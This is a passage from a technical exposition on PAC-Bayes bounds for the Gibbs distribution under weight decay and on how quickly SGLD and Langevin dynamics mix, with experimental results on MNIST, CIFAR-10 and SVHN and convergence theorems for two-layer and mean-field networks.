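The small $\mathrm{kl}(a\|b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$ is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $a$ and $b$. It grows as training and test error move apart. On the right, $\delta$ is the risk of drawing a training set so unrepresentative that the bound fails. The logarithm containing $\delta$ adds little to the bound. It is 9.9 when $N = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, so the bound depends almost entirely on the KL divergence per training example.

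Two consequences are easier to read. The gap is never more than the square root of half the right-hand side:

$$E_D(q) - E_S(q) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

If the training error is zero, the test error is at most the right-hand side itself, which shrinks like $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt{N}$.

The proof shows why the prior has to come before the data. Take one weight vector $\theta$ without looking at the training set. Its training error is an average over $N$ independent examples, so it rarely strays far from the test error, and Maurer's result is that $e^{N\,\mathrm{kl}}$ has an expected value of at most $2\sqrt{N}$. The same holds after averaging over $\theta$ drawn from $\pi$, because $\pi$ doesn't depend on the data. Markov's inequality then limits that average to $2\sqrt{N}/\delta$, except with probability $\delta$. Only the last step involves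 $q$. For any function $F$ of the weights,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[F] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi) + \ln \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{F}\big],$$

and setting $F = N\,\mathrm{kl}$ gives the bound, since $\mathrm{kl}$ is convex. Because $q$ enters so late, it can depend on the data in any way at all.

For weight decay, this means $\lambda$ must be fixed in advance, while $\beta$ can be tuned as long as $\gamma$ changes with it. Choosing the best of 20 values of $\lambda$ after seeing the data is also valid if the bound for each value uses $\delta/20$ in place of $\delta$, which adds only $\ln 20 \approx 3$ to the numerator.

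The bound above applies to the average over many draws, but training usually produces one network. Maurer and colleagues prove a version for a single draw $\theta$. It replaces the KL divergence with $\ln\big(q(\theta)/\pi(\theta)\big)$, and its failure probability $\delta$ also includes the chance of an unlucky draw.

### The Gibbs distribution as the best trade-off

Write $p_\beta$ for the Gibbs distribution at inverse temperature $\beta$, with $\lambda$ held fixed, and $Z_\beta = \mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{-\beta L_S}]$ for its normalising constant relative to the prior. Then $\ln(p_\beta/\pi) = -\beta L_S - \ln Z_\beta$. Putting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives, for any $q$,

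$$\mathbb{E}_q[L_S] + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi) \;=\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\beta) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z_\beta.$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the one before it is zero when $q = p_\beta$ and positive otherwise. So the Gibbs distribution is the unique minimiser of the training loss plus the KL divergence from the prior divided by $\beta$. Less noise reduces the weight on the KL divergence, so the minimiser moves further from the prior.

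This trade-off appears in a PAC-Bayes bound too. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then for any $\beta$ below $2N$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_D(q) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\beta/2N}\left(\mathbb{E}_q[L_S] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $L_D(q)$ is the average population loss. The Gibbs distribution at that $\beta$ minimises the right-hand side. No other way of using the training set, with this prior, gets a better value out of this particular bound. The optimality is for the loss in the exponent, though. For a classifier trained on cross-entropy, some other distribution might well give a better bound on the share of wrong labels.

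### A ceiling from the loss of untrained networks

The KL divergence of a deep network's Gibbs distribution has no formula, but a ceiling on it takes two lines. Average $\ln(p_\beta/\pi)$ under $p_\beta$, then under $\pi$, and subtract. The constant $\ln Z_\beta$ cancels:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\beta\,\|\,\pi) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_\beta) = \beta\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[L_S] - \mathbb{E}_{p_\beta}[L_S]\big).$$

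Dropping the second divergence and the final loss, neither of which is negative, leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\beta\,\|\,\pi) \;\le\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[L_S].$$

Harel and colleagues use this argument and extend the bound to every moment of training, provided the initial weights are drawn from the prior. The bound does not include the number of weights or the smoothness of the loss. Raginsky and colleagues had already proved a guarantee for the Gibbs distribution by showing that it changes little when one training example changes.

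The bound on test error stops being useful at about $\beta = N$. A binary classifier that starts with outputs near zero has a logistic loss of $\ln 2$. If it reaches zero training error, the bound on its test error is $1 - 2^{-\beta/N}$, ignoring a small logarithmic term. That is 16% at $\beta = N/4$, 29% at $N/2$ and 50% at $N$, which is no better than guessing. Harel and colleagues used SGLD to train networks to distinguish two groups of handwritten digits from MNIST. At $\beta = 0.4N$, the square-root version of their bound on the generalisation gap was 0.38, and the measured gap was 0.008. At $\beta = N$, the bound was 0.60 and the measured gap was 0.012.

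Better constants in the bound would not help much. The bound depends on the data only through the loss of untrained networks, which is about the same whether the labels are true or random. A large network at low temperature can memorise random labels, so a bound that gives about the same value for both kinds of label can't show that a network trained on true labels generalises.

### The cost in the regression example

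In the linear regression example the Gibbs distribution and the prior are both Gaussian, so the true cost is available for comparison. Along a direction where the training loss has curvature $a$ and the Gibbs distribution has mean $\mu$, the KL divergence is

$$\frac12\left[\ln\frac{\beta a+\lambda}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda}{\beta a+\lambda} - 1 + \lambda\mu^2\right].$$

The first three terms come from narrowing the distribution from the prior's variance $1/\lambda$ to $1/(\beta a+\lambda)$, and the last comes from moving its centre away from zero. With $\beta = 1{,}000$, $\lambda = 100$ and curvatures close to 1, narrowing adds 0.744 nats in each of the 100 directions, or 74.4 in all. The squared length of the mean is 0.83, which adds 41.4. The total is about 116 nats.

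The ceiling is much higher. A draw from the prior has an average training loss of $\frac12(1 + 1 + 0.25) = 1.125$. The three terms come from the spread of the prior, the distance from its mean to the true weights, and the label noise. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 1,125 nats. The excess equals the sum of the two terms dropped in the derivation, which are the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_\beta)$, at 836 nats and the final training loss times $\beta$, at 173 nats.

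Squared error has no upper limit, so the PAC-Bayes bound doesn't apply to it directly. The bound does apply, for example, to the share of predictions that miss the label by more than 1, which is about 9% on both training and fresh data. With $N = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound guarantees a test share of at most 14% if we use the true KL divergence, and at most 28% if we use the upper bound on that divergence. For a single draw, the log density ratio replaces the KL divergence. It is 116 ± 7 nats, so one network gets nearly the same guarantee as the average over draws.

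Directions that the data leave unconstrained add nothing to the KL divergence, because with $a = 0$ and $\mu = 0$ the bracket is $\ln 1 + 1 - 1 + 0 = 0$. Adding a million inputs that are always zero would add a million weights to the model and leave the KL divergence at 116 nats. Directions with curvature well below the decay coefficient $\gamma$ add very little. At $a = \gamma/10$, narrowing adds 0.0022 nats per direction, so 10,000 such directions add 22 nats. A PAC-Bayes bound can therefore be informative for a network with far more weights than examples.

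Changing $\lambda$ while keeping $\beta = 1{,}000$ shows what the strength of the decay does to the cost.

| Prior | Narrowing | Moving the centre | KL divergence | Ceiling | Population loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 1$ ($\gamma = 0.001$) | 295 | 0.5 | 296 | 50,625 | 0.177 |
| $\lambda = 10$ ($\gamma = 0.01$) | 181 | 5 | 186 | 5,625 | 0.176 |
| $\lambda = 100$ ($\gamma = 0.1$) | 74 | 41 | 116 | 1,125 | 0.176 |
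| $\lambda = 1{,}000$ ($\gamma = 1$) | 10 | 125 | 135 | 675 | 0.276 |
| $\lambda = 10{,}000$ ($\gamma = 10$) | 0.2 | 41 | 42 | 630 | 0.543 |

When decay is weak, the prior is broad, and each tenfold reduction in $\lambda$ adds about 115 nats to the divergence of the Gibbs distribution from the prior. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 100 therefore makes the guarantee on test error much tighter, although the population loss hardly changes. Among settings that still learn well, the divergence is smallest for $\lambda$ between about 100 and 150, close to where the prior variance equals the mean square of the true weights. With stronger decay, moving the centre of the distribution away from zero adds more to the divergence. At $\lambda = 10{,}000$ the divergence is small because the model has learned very little. For comparison, weights fixed at zero would have a population loss of 0.625.

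The upper bound is 10 times the true value at $\lambda = 100$ and 171 times the true value at $\lambda = 1$. A broad prior contains many weight vectors with a very large loss, and the bound includes their full loss even though a little training gets rid of them.

### The KL divergence as an area

Maurer and colleagues replace the ceiling with an exact expression that the training set can estimate. Let $\ell(b) = \mathbb{E}_{p_b}[L_S]$ be the average training loss of the Gibbs distribution at inverse temperature $b$. Differentiating the normalising constant gives

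$$\frac{d}{db}\big(-\ln Z_b\big) = \ell(b), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{db} = -\mathrm{Var}_{p_b}(L_S) \le 0.$$

Since $Z_0 = 1$, integrating from 0 to $\beta$ yields $-\ln Z_\beta = \int_0^\beta \ell(b)\,db$, and so

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\beta\,\|\,\pi) = \int_0^\beta \big(\ell(b) - \ell(\beta)\big)\,db.$$

The average training loss never rises as inverse temperature increases. When the loss is plotted against inverse temperature, the KL divergence is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at its final height. The ceiling is the area of the whole rectangle of width $\beta$ and height $\ell(0)$. In the regression example, the curve starts at 1.125, falls to 0.50 by $b = 100$ and ends at 0.173. The area under it is 289, and subtracting the 173 below the final height gives the 116 nats found above.

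Physicists have long used this identity under the name thermodynamic integration. Maurer and colleagues write that researchers studying generalisation seem to have overlooked it, and that they found a partial precedent in a paper by Ujváry and colleagues only after submitting their own.

The prior stays the same along the whole curve, so the fixed-$\lambda$ convention applies and the noisiest runs need the strongest decay.

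The area is larger for random labels than for true labels, even at temperatures so low that the training error is near zero for both. At high temperature the noise keeps the process out of small regions of weight space, so the loss can fall while $b$ is small only if good solutions have a large share of the prior probability. They do with true labels, but with random labels the loss stays high until $b$ is large, so the area grows larger.

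The PAC-Bayes bound also sets a minimum for that area. A network that memorises random binary labels has a training error of 0 and a test error of one half, and $\mathrm{kl}(0\|\tfrac12) = \ln 2$, so the KL divergence must be at least about $0.69N$ nats, ignoring the bound's logarithmic term. With true labels it can be far smaller. Ujváry and colleagues drew weights for small networks at $\beta = N$ with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that gives the weights momentum and rejects some moves to correct for its finite step size. On 60,000 MNIST digits sorted into odd and even, the area was 0.0195 nats per image. The networks had a training error of 4.0% and a test error of 4.2%, and the bound on test error was 10.8%.

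They also fitted the usual substitute for the Gibbs distribution, a Gaussian in which all weights are independent. It stayed closer to the prior, at 0.0105 nats per image, but its training error was 9.6% and its bound was 16.4%. For ten-way digit recognition, the two bounds were 17.6% and 20.7%. These figures depend on the sampler having converged and on its retained samples being effectively independent. Ujváry and colleagues ran extensive diagnostics but acknowledge that nobody can fully verify these assumptions.

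### Experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Maurer and colleagues used larger networks and lower temperatures, mostly with SGLD. They trained on 8,000 images at nine inverse temperatures from 0 to 64,000, which is $8N$, and estimated the area from the average training loss at each. The MNIST task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the CIFAR-10 task was to tell animals from vehicles. They repeated every run with random labels.

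The curves matched the theory's predictions. On MNIST with true labels, the training error of a network with two hidden layers fell from 50% to 17% at $\beta = 500$ and to 10% at $\beta = 1{,}000$. On CIFAR-10 the training error fell more slowly at first, and the network later overfitted more. With random labels the training error eventually dropped to about 10% or less, while the bound on the test error stayed above 50%, as it should.

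| Task and network | Bound at $\beta = 1{,}000$ | Test error at $\beta = 64{,}000$ | Bound at $\beta = 64{,}000$ | Calibration factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 17.7% | 5.0% | 8.6% | 0.77 |
| MNIST, three hidden layers | 23.5% | 5.5% | 13.1% | 0.26 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 (convolutional) | 8.9% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | 29.1% | 17.2% | 22.7% | 0.89 |
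| CIFAR-10, three hidden layers | 36.4% | 17.8% | 28.1% | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 (convolutional) | 23.3% | 9.0% | 20.3% | 0.18 |

In all six cases the bound is above the test error and well below 50%, at a temperature where the older bound is vacuous. The bound at $\beta = 1{,}000$ also ranks the three networks on each task in the same order as their test errors at $\beta = 64{,}000$, though three networks per task is a small sample. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, a fully connected network and a VGG-16 showed the same pattern, with calibration factors of 0.14 and 0.17.

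Maurer and colleagues also compared their method with networks that María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had trained to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound directly. On the full ten-digit MNIST task, the fully connected network of Maurer and colleagues had a test error of 3.4% and a bound of 24.7%. The best earlier bound was 31.6%, for a network with a test error of 9.2%. For convolutional networks, the bound improved only slightly, from 21.7% to 20.3%. Unlike the earlier bounds, those of Maurer and colleagues are not guarantees.

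Weight decay was very weak in most of these runs. The prior had a standard deviation of 5, so $\lambda$ was 0.04 and the decay coefficient at $\beta = 64{,}000$ was about 0.0000006. At the learning rate of 0.01, a weight that doesn't affect the loss would need 160 million steps to shrink by a factor of 2.7. They stopped each run when a slow average of the training loss stopped falling, which shows that the loss had levelled off but not that the weights had reached the Gibbs distribution.

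### The calibration against random labels

The tight bounds in the table depend on the calibration factor, which is justified only in a simplified case. The area formula holds for the Gibbs distribution, but SGLD with a practical step size samples from a different distribution. Maurer and colleagues calculate that, even with favourable values for the unknown constants, existing theory could distinguish neighbouring temperatures only at a step size of around $10^{-7}$, whereas they used 0.01 and 0.005.

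So they corrected the area by experiment. Let $A$ be the estimated area for true labels and $\bar A$ the one for random labels. They found the smallest factor $r$ for which the bound computed from $r\bar A$ reaches the known test error of one half at every temperature, and then used $rA$ in the bound for true labels. This correction uses no test data, but it assumes that the KL divergences of the two SGLD runs have the same ratio as the two areas.

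Every factor they report is below 1, so the correction tightens the bound in each case. For LeNet-5, it cuts the area to a twelfth. Some reduction is reasonable because, in the linear case, a finite step size makes the sampled distribution too wide, which inflates the training loss and therefore the area. But the size of the reduction depends on a second assumption, that the PAC-Bayes bound is tight for random labels. That bound gives only a minimum for the KL divergence, and the calibration shrinks $\bar A$ until it equals that minimum. If the true divergence is larger, $rA$ is too small and the bound is too optimistic. This risk is probably greatest for the convolutional networks, which fitted random labels poorly. The poor fit lowers the minimum and may explain why their factors are so small.

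The argument for equal ratios is a sketch for Bayesian linear regression as $\beta$ goes to infinity. In the regression formula above, the labels affect only the term $\lambda\mu^2$, which levels off, while the logarithm grows with $\beta$ regardless of the labels. Both ratios therefore tend to 1, and they agree because the difference between true and random labels becomes negligible next to the logarithm. In the experiments, the bounds are useful precisely because the two areas differ, and the sketch doesn't cover that case.

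Maurer and colleagues found that the calibrated bound stayed above the test error in every case they tried, including other losses and full-gradient training. Repeating the two-layer experiments with ten random seeds moved the factor by only about 0.02, so the procedure is reproducible. The bound also agrees closely with the test error, which makes it a good predictor so far. They describe this tightness as a purely experimental finding that still needs a theoretical explanation.

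## How long does training take to reach the Gibbs distribution?

The bounds on test error above apply to a draw from the Gibbs distribution. Training produces such a draw only if it runs long enough to mix, meaning that it comes close to its stationary distribution. How long this takes depends on the shape of the loss. Weight decay controls that shape far from the origin but has little effect on the barriers between minima closer in, and these barriers can make mixing take longer than any feasible training run.

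### Dissipativity from weight decay

Weight decay guarantees the dissipativity condition, $\theta\cdot\nabla U \ge m\|\theta\|^2 - b$, if the training loss is $K$-Lipschitz, meaning that its gradient is never longer than $K$:

$$\theta\cdot\nabla U = \gamma\|\theta\|^2 + \theta\cdot\nabla L_S \;\ge\; \gamma\|\theta\|^2 - K\|\theta\| \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta\|^2 - \frac{K^2}{2\gamma}.$$

The last step holds because the difference between the two sides is a perfect square. So $m = \gamma/2$ and $b = K^2/(2\gamma)$, the constants that Raginsky and colleagues give for weight decay.

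Without noise, $\|\theta\|^2$ changes at the rate $-2\,\theta\cdot\nabla U \le 2b - 2m\|\theta\|^2$, so the weights end up in a ball of radius $\sqrt{b/m} = K/\gamma$. At that distance the decay term, $\gamma\|\theta\|$, is as large as the loss gradient can ever be. With $K = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.0001$ the radius is 10,000, so the weights are only loosely confined. All the minima lie inside the ball, but there can be any number of them.

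The loss of a deep network is not Lipschitz in its weights, because the layers multiply each other. For a network with two weights, output $w_1w_2$ and loss $\frac12(w_1w_2 - 1)^2$, the derivative with respect to $w_1$ is $w_2(w_1w_2-1)$, which is 990 when both weights are 10 and almost a million when both are 100. The Gibbs distribution still exists, but that doesn't guarantee that training is dissipative. The one-weight loss $1 + \sin(w^2)$ has a Gibbs distribution for every positive $\gamma$, yet for $\gamma < 2$ gradient descent on the loss plus weight decay pushes the weight outwards at points arbitrarily far from zero, with a strength that grows with distance.

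Some deep networks satisfy dissipativity for a different reason. If a network has $D$ linear or ReLU layers without biases, multiplying all its weights by $c > 0$ multiplies its output $f$ by $c^D$, so $\theta\cdot\nabla f = Df$. With squared error, each example then contributes $\theta\cdot\nabla\ell = Df(f-y) \ge -Dy^2/4$, which gives dissipativity with $m = \gamma$ without a Lipschitz condition. But the convergence theorems below also need an $M$-smooth loss, one whose gradient changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance. In the two-weight network the second derivative with respect to $w_1$ is $w_2^2$, which is unbounded. Deep networks fall outside these theorems more because their losses are not $M$-smooth than because they are not dissipative.

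### Log-Sobolev and Poincaré inequalities

Dissipativity keeps the process from wandering off but gives no speed of mixing. For that, the theory uses inequalities about the stationary distribution. The log-Sobolev inequality with constant $C$ requires, for every distribution $p$ over the weights,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_\infty) \;\le\; \frac{C}{2}\;\mathbb{E}_p\Big\|\nabla\ln\frac{p}{p_\infty}\Big\|^2.$$

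Under Langevin dynamics the KL divergence falls at a rate of $1/\beta$ times the expectation on the right. If the inequality holds, the divergence can't be large while its rate of decline is small, and it follows that

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_\infty) \;\le\; e^{-2t/(\beta C)}\;\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\infty).$$

A Poincaré inequality is a weaker condition, requiring the variance of any smooth function $h$ under $p_\infty$ to be at most $C_P\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla h\|^2$. It also gives exponential convergence, but in a measure of distance that can be very large at the start. The spectral gap is $1/C_P$, and $C_P$ is never larger than $C$.

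Weight decay alone gives a good constant when the training loss is convex. The Gaussian factor has $C = 1/\lambda$, and the Bakry–Émery criterion shows that multiplying it by $e^{-\beta L_S}$ with a convex $L_S$ can't make the constant worse, so the exponent is at least $2\gamma t$ whatever the number of weights and the temperature. In the regression example with $\beta = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, a process initialised from the prior starts 836 nats from the Gibbs distribution. Decay alone guarantees that it is within 0.01 nats by time 57, or 5,700 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Including the curvature of the loss, which is at least about 0.8 in every direction, reduces this to about 620 steps.

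The guarantee weakens quickly without convexity. If the loss varies by at most $r$ over the whole weight space, a result of Holley and Stroock shows that the Gaussian constant is multiplied by at most $e^{\beta r}$. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) combines the same two criteria for a distribution on a bounded set, where the exponent stays small because the reference Gaussian can be as wide as the set. In training, the Gaussian's width can't be chosen this way, and at $\beta = 1{,}000$ and $r = 1$ the factor is $e^{1000}$.

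### The theorem of Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky

Raginsky and colleagues turn these ingredients into a guarantee for SGLD. They assume a non-negative, $M$-smooth loss that is dissipative for each example separately, with the penalty included. Let $U_D$ be the penalised population loss, $U^*$ its lowest value, $\theta_k$ the weights after $k$ steps and $\hat\theta$ a draw from the Gibbs distribution. They split the excess risk in three:

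$$\mathbb{E}\,U_D(\theta_k) - U^* = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,U_D(\theta_k) - \mathbb{E}\,U_D(\hat\theta)}_{\text{mixing error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,U_D(\hat\theta) - \mathbb{E}\,U(\hat\theta)}_{\text{Gibbs gap}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,U(\hat\theta) - U^*}_{\text{noise cost}}.$$

Up to constants and logarithms, the sizes are:

| Part | Size | Shrinks with |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing error | $\beta(\beta+d)^2\,C_P\,\big(B^{-1/4}\ln\frac1\varepsilon + \varepsilon\big)$ | more steps, smaller steps, larger batches |
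| Gibbs gap | $(\beta+d)^2\,C_P / N$ | more training examples |
| Noise cost | $d\ln(\beta+1)/\beta$ | less noise |

Here $C_P$ is the largest Poincaré constant over all training sets. For a chosen $\varepsilon$, the step size is at most $(\varepsilon/\ln\frac1\varepsilon)^4$ and the number of steps is about $\beta(\beta+d)\,C_P\,\varepsilon^{-4}$, times logarithmic factors.

Continuous Langevin dynamics approaches the Gibbs distribution exponentially fast, but in this analysis SGLD drifts away from the continuous process in proportion to the elapsed time, at a rate that depends on the step size and the batch size. To keep the mixing error small, one first chooses a long enough time and then small enough steps and large enough batches. The resulting settings are extreme. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the step size is at most 0.0000036, and the paper suggests a batch size of at least one over the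 step size, about 281,000, to offset the minibatch noise.

The Gibbs gap follows from stability, the fact that the distribution barely moves when one training example changes. Replace example $z$ by $z'$. The two Gibbs densities differ by a factor proportional to $e^{-\frac{\beta}{N}(\ell(\theta,z)-\ell(\theta,z'))}$, and the penalty cancels. If each example's loss is $K$-Lipschitz, the gradient of the log ratio is at most $2\beta K/N$, and the log-Sobolev inequality gives

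$$\mathrm{KL}(p_S\,\|\,p_{S'}) \;\le\; \frac{C}{2}\Big(\frac{2\beta K}{N}\Big)^2 = \frac{2C\beta^2K^2}{N^2}.$$

A log-Sobolev inequality also implies that one distribution can be turned into the other by moving the weights a root-mean-square distance of at most $\sqrt{2C\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which here is $2C\beta K/N$. Moving the weights that far changes the loss on any example by at most $2C\beta K^2/N$. This bound also applies to the expected generalisation gap, because a training example differs from a fresh one only in having been used in training. Raginsky and colleagues do the same for smooth losses whose gradients grow with the weights.

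If the loss is convex as well, then $C \le 1/(\beta\gamma)$ and the limit becomes $2K^2/(\gamma N)$. This limit no longer depends on the temperature, and stronger decay gives a smaller gap. With $K = 1$ and $N = 60{,}000$, the limit is 0.0033 at $\gamma = 0.01$ and 0.33 at $\gamma = 0.0001$. For a network, $C$ has no such upper bound, and the gap is small only if mixing is fast.

### Which part of the exponential is unavoidable

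Without further structure, Raginsky and colleagues show only that $C_P$ is at most exponential in $\beta + d$. They call this estimate very conservative. Dissipativity quickly returns the process to a ball of squared radius $4(d+b\beta)/(m\beta)$, but the bound they use inside the ball is crude because it treats the whole variation of the loss there as a barrier.

For 100 weights, $\beta = 1{,}000$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $K = M = 1$, the ball's radius is about 20 and a smooth loss could vary by 204 across it. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives an exponent of 204,000 in the bound. Halving the decay enlarges the ball and raises the exponent to 808,000. Weaker decay therefore makes the general guarantee much worse, even if the real landscape has no barrier.

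Particular problems can avoid the worst-case dependence on $d$, but the exponential dependence on $\beta$ remains whenever the loss has several local minima. Raginsky and colleagues cite sharp two-sided estimates by Anton Bovier and colleagues, which show that the spectral gap then shrinks exponentially in $\beta$. Suppose the earlier solutions A and B, with losses 0.10 and 0.11, lie in one dimension and the loss between them peaks at 0.12. To get from B to A, the noise has to push the weights against the gradient until the loss has risen by 0.01. If the curvature has magnitude 1 at B and at the peak, the Eyring–Kramers formula gives an average waiting time of about $2\pi e^{0.01\beta}$.

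| Inverse temperature | Odds of A against B at stationarity | Steps to get from B to A at $\eta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 500$ | 148 to 1 | 93,000 |
| $\beta = 1{,}000$ | 22,026 to 1 | 14 million |
| $\beta = 2{,}000$ | 490 million to 1 | 300 billion |

At temperatures where the Gibbs distribution puts much more probability on A than on B, a process that starts near B won't find A. Weight decay doesn't remove the barrier between the two solutions unless it is strong enough to change the loss there.

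The three parts of the theorem therefore conflict. The error from the noise is small only if $\beta$ is well above $d$, but then $C_P$, which appears in the other two parts, may be exponentially large. Raginsky and colleagues suggest $\beta$ of order $\ln N$, which for fixed $d$ gives an excess risk that falls as $1/\ln N$ after a number of steps exponential in $d$. For $N = 60{,}000$, $\ln N$ is about 11, and training at that $\beta$ would be far too noisy for a network with many weights.

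One way to avoid the dependence on $d$ is to train on a smoothed loss, which averages $e^{-\beta U}$ over a Gaussian neighbourhood of each point, restricted to a ball of radius $R$. If the Gaussian has variance $1/(\beta s)$, the Poincaré constant is at most $e^{4\beta sR^2}/(\beta s)$, which does not depend on $d$. But each gradient of the smoothed loss is an average over a small Gibbs distribution, which is easy to sample when $s$ exceeds the smoothness constant $M$. The exponent in the bound is then at least $4\beta MR^2$.

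### Sharper rates since 2017

Zhang, Akyildiz and colleagues (2019) prove, in *Nonasymptotic estimates for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics under local conditions*, that the error from SGLD's step size stays of order $\sqrt\eta$ however long the algorithm runs, whereas the earlier bound grew with the number of steps. They measure distance by the average displacement, not its root mean square. They also need dissipativity only on average over the data, not for each example. This matters even for linear regression without weight decay, because the loss of a single example is flat in every direction perpendicular to its input. The number of steps their theorem requires still contains a factor exponential in $d/\beta$, and it depends on the contraction rate of the continuous process, which barriers make exponentially small in $\beta$.

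The most explicit recent rates are those of Naldi, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Langevin for Nonconvex Optimization*. For exact gradients, they show that the penalised training loss comes within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum, on average, after about

$$\frac{\beta^2\,d\,C^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

steps, ignoring logarithms and fixed constants. They work out the corresponding figure for Raginsky and colleagues as $\beta^7C^5/\varepsilon^4$. Earlier proofs went from KL divergence to a distance between weights and from there to the loss, and the detour costs extra powers of $C$. Naldi and colleagues go from the KL divergence to the loss directly. If $C$ is $e^{10}$, the change from $C^5$ to $C^2$ reduces that factor from about $5\times10^{21}$ to $5\times10^8$. The rate is still exponential in $\beta$ wherever $C$ is.

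For a convex loss with weight decay, $C \le 1/(\beta\gamma)$, so the formula becomes $d/(\gamma\varepsilon)^2$, or about a million steps for $d = 100$ and $\gamma = \varepsilon = 0.1$. The 620 steps found above are for the continuous process, so nearly all of the million come from the discretisation, or from the proof's handling of it.

The rate also requires $\beta$ to be of order $d/\varepsilon$, and Naldi and colleagues point out that even a quadratic loss needs $\beta \ge d/(2\varepsilon)$. For 400,000 weights and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this lower bound is two million, about thirty times the largest value in the experiments of Maurer and colleagues. But the requirement applies to the penalised loss, so a network with many flat directions may fit its data well at a much smaller $\beta$.

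Naldi and colleagues' experiments show the trade-off between precision and speed. They ran the algorithm, with gradients estimated from function values, on three standard test functions with many local minima, in 10, 50 and 100 dimensions and with a fixed budget of evaluations. Results improved as $\beta$ rose, but could get worse when $\beta$ was very large, because the process no longer had time to approach its more concentrated target distribution.

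### Two-layer networks

For networks with one hidden layer, the abstract assumptions can be checked. Kumar, Jha and Mukherjee (2025), in *Langevin Monte-Carlo Provably Learns Depth Two Neural Nets*, train only the weights into the hidden layer and keep the output weights $a$ fixed. The activation is bounded and smooth, such as tanh, and the data are arbitrary apart from a limit $X$ on the length of the inputs and, for regression, a limit on the labels. For squared error and tanh, their theorem needs

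$$\gamma > 2X^2\|a\|^2,$$

and a quarter of that for the logistic loss. The number of hidden units doesn't appear, so the same decay works at any width as long as $\|a\|$ stays fixed.

Above this threshold the penalised loss is a Villani function, meaning that $\frac{\beta}{2}\|\nabla U\|^2 - \Delta U$ goes to infinity far from the origin, where $\Delta U$ is the sum of the second derivatives. The slope then dominates the curvature far out, which is enough for a Poincaré inequality. *Global Convergence of SGD On Two Layer Neural Nets* (2022) had already used this argument for a continuous-time model of SGD. Kumar and colleagues extend it to the step-by-step Langevin algorithm with full gradients. Following the three-part split, they bound the excess population risk by the sum of a term proportional to $C_P/N$, a noise term of about $d/(2\beta)$ times a logarithm, and a mixing error that can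 be made as small as desired by taking more steps. The running time is proportional to $C_P$.

The theorem holds for any width and any data, but it gives no estimate of $C_P$, which is finite but could be exponential in the number of weights. Kumar and colleagues list bounding $C_P$ as a very challenging open question.

The threshold seems to be an artifact of the proof. With a bounded activation and fixed output weights, the loss is Lipschitz in the trainable weights, so the derivation at the start of this section gives dissipativity for every positive $\gamma$. Kumar and colleagues mention a perturbation argument that gives a log-Sobolev inequality for a Lipschitz loss plus a quadratic penalty. They prefer the Villani approach because it gives a smaller Poincaré constant and extends to some losses that are not Lipschitz.

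It matters that the threshold is avoidable, because weight decay that strong keeps the network from fitting the data well. In their regression experiment, the target is $2\sin(\pi x)$ on the interval from $-\frac12$ to $\frac12$, the output weights have length 2, and the threshold is $\gamma = 2$. That is 400 times the 0.005 that D'Angelo and colleagues used for an image classifier. At $\beta = 10{,}000$ and widths from 16 to 1,024, the training loss ended between 1.50 and 1.56 and the test loss between 1.64 and 1.69. A network that always outputs zero has a mean squared error of 2 on this target, so training removed only about a quarter of that error. Smaller output weights lower the threshold but don't help much, because the hidden weights must then grow in inverse proportion to produce the same output. While tanh is nearly linear, the penalty at the threshold therefore stays the same.

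Kumar and colleagues argue that weight decay doesn't dominate training, since label noise noticeably changed the final loss. They found that AdamW and Langevin dynamics reached similar losses at the same decay, and that the two stayed comparable below the threshold. This agreement supports Langevin dynamics as a model of ordinary training on this one-dimensional problem, but it isn't evidence that either method had mixed.

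### Very wide networks

Another line of work makes the training problem convex by optimising over the distribution of neurons instead of their weights. If a hidden layer's output is the average of the outputs of its $n$ neurons, the network depends only on the distribution $\mu$ of neurons. This dependence is linear, so mixing two distributions half and half gives the average of the two networks. When the loss is convex in the network's output, the training loss $F(\mu)$ is therefore convex in $\mu$, although it isn't convex in the weights.

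In mean-field Langevin dynamics, $n$ goes to infinity and each neuron follows a noisy gradient with weight decay. The noise per neuron has a fixed inverse temperature $\beta_1$, which corresponds to $\beta = n\beta_1$ for the network as a whole. The process then descends the free energy

$$E(\mu) = F(\mu) + \frac{1}{\beta_1}\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi),$$

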